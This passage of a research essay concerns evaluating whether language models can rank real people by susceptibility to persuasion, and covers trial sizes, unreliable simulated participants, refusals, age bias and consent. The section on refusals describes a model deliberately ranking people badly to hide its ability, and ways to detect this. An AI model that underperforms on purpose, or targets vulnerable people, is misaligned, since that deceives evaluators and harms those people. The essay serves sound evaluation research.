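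The model can rank everyone at the start, so researchers don't need to recruit the chosen people separately. They can then randomly assign each person to get no message, the generic one or a tailored one. The whole sample serves as the random people, and the top fifth of the ranking as the chosen people. If outcomes vary as much as before, three groups of about 7,600 people each would be enough to detect either the 2 points from selection or the 1 point from tailoring. Detecting the extra point from combining them would take about 30,000 people in each of the two groups that get messages. Few research teams could afford that many participants, so most would have to report the extra effect as uncertain.

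The model should also rank people separately for the tailored messages. The people who respond most to a standard letter may not respond most to a personal one, so using the same ranking for both could understate the combined effect of target selection and tailoring.

### Why simulated people are not a substitute

Using language models as participants would be much cheaper than recruiting 10,500 people, but relying on these models is dangerous, as Dementaviciute and colleagues' October 2026 comparison of nine persuasion tests shows. The researchers adapted the tests to a common set-up, with tasks that included persuading someone to eat less meat, winning agreement on a social issue and tricking someone into saying a secret word. In seven of the tests, GPT-4.1-mini played the target.

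Most of the tests were internally consistent. When the researchers split a test's questions randomly in half, the two halves ranked the models similarly, with correlations of at least 0.82 in eight of the nine tests. But different tests ranked the models differently. The average correlation between tests was 0.25, and correcting for noise raised it only to 0.29, so the tests seem to measure different things.

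The tests agreed least about the most advanced models, which matter most for safety. The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten smaller models but zero among the five most advanced. Five tests of honest persuasion agreed moderately well, at 0.56, while three tests of manipulation hardly agreed with one another or with the rest, though there are too few tests to be sure of that pattern. Some of the agreement reflected general ability, since the average correlation fell to 0.15 once the researchers removed the part that scores on two ordinary benchmarks could predict.

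The meat test used two simulated people, one easy to persuade and one hard. The models' rankings for the two had a correlation of −0.30, so models that ranked higher with one had a weak tendency to rank lower with the other. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) likewise found no clear leader when models tried to influence other models, because their ranking changed with the target and the setting.

A test of target selection on simulated people could have the same weakness, giving consistent scores without measuring how well a model can pick out real people. In some cases it would measure only reading comprehension. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) writes each simulated person's vulnerability into that person's instructions, so that the "gullible" one, for instance, becomes confused when given a lot of data or jargon. A model could pick this character out of a list just by understanding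 the description. If the researchers hid the description, the model would have to guess how another language model behaves, and simulated participants often respond differently from people. Simulated participants are still useful for finding mistakes in the procedure before a trial with real ones.

### When a model won't rank people

Refusals could hide a model's ability to rank people by susceptibility, as they do in tests of persuasion. How often a model refuses depends heavily on the task. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce another model in 95% of conversations, to deceive it in 69%, and to persuade it in 13%.

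Some refusals are hard to notice. In one of the nine persuasion tests, a model has to write a paragraph supporting a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Its overall score therefore depended more on how often it declined to argue for the claim than on how well it persuaded when it did.

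A reluctant model might give everyone the same score or deliberately rank them badly, and either would look like a lack of ability. Researchers could ask for the same ranking twice, once as who would benefit most from a reminder and once as who would be easiest to manipulate. If the first ranking is much better, the model has the ability and is holding back on the second. Developers can also test a version of the model from before its safety training. If anyone can download the model, outsiders could train it briefly on correct rankings from another trial. A large improvement after a few examples would suggest that it already had most of the ability.

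None of this shows whether a model would seek out susceptible people without being asked. To test that, researchers could give it a quota of sign-ups and a list of invented people, and let it choose whom to write to. They could add a sentence about debt or bereavement to some of the profiles, much as Jiang and colleagues did with customers' messages, to see whether the model then prioritizes those people.

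### Stereotypes about age and group

A model might score well just by ranking the oldest people first. If a message moves people over 65 by 8 points and everyone else by 2, a ranking based only on age will score highly, but the same ranking could fail badly with a different message. Comparing the model's score with that of an age-only ranking partly shows whether the model is relying on age. Scoring the model separately within each age group shows more, because a model that uses only age will do no better than chance there. Researchers can also change the age in a profile, leave everything else the same, and see how far the person moves in the ranking.

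A model may also rank people less accurately in some groups than in others. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compared three recent models' predictions with the answers of 340 survey respondents. On one question, all three models made their largest errors for people aged 56 and over. On another, every model's errors were associated with party identification. A model could therefore score well overall but rank older people poorly, which would matter in an evaluation of fraud risk. The test would need enough older participants to score them separately.

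### Consent, privacy and publication

People who joined a trial of reminders did not agree to let an AI system judge how easily they can be influenced. Researchers can ask for that consent in a new trial, but to reuse data from an old one they would need to contact the participants again or ask an ethics committee whether the original consent covers the new use. Emails and chat histories raise another consent problem because they include messages from friends and relatives who never joined any study.

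Removing names gives limited protection, since a profile of 127,000 characters can easily identify someone. It would be safer to run the model on computers that the researchers control, or under a contract that forbids the developer to keep the profiles. The researchers should delete the individual scores once they have evaluated the ranking, because the scores order real people by susceptibility, and Epsilon's fraudulent clients were paying for that kind of list.

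The trial's outcomes could stay on a secure server. A developer would submit a ranking and get back only an overall score, with its confidence interval and the scores of the rival rankings. This would keep the outcomes out of future models' training data, so the same trial could be reused for several years. The server would have to limit the number of submissions and round the scores. Otherwise a developer could submit thousands of slightly different rankings and work out who had responded.

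How much researchers should publish depends on the message they tested. Knowing which students respond to a reminder about financial aid would hardly help a criminal, so researchers could describe that trial almost completely. After a phishing test, they should withhold the characteristics that best predicted who clicked and the prompts that produced the best rankings. They could still publish the sample size, the refusal rates and how the model compared with the alternatives, and let independent researchers check the withheld details under a confidentiality agreement.
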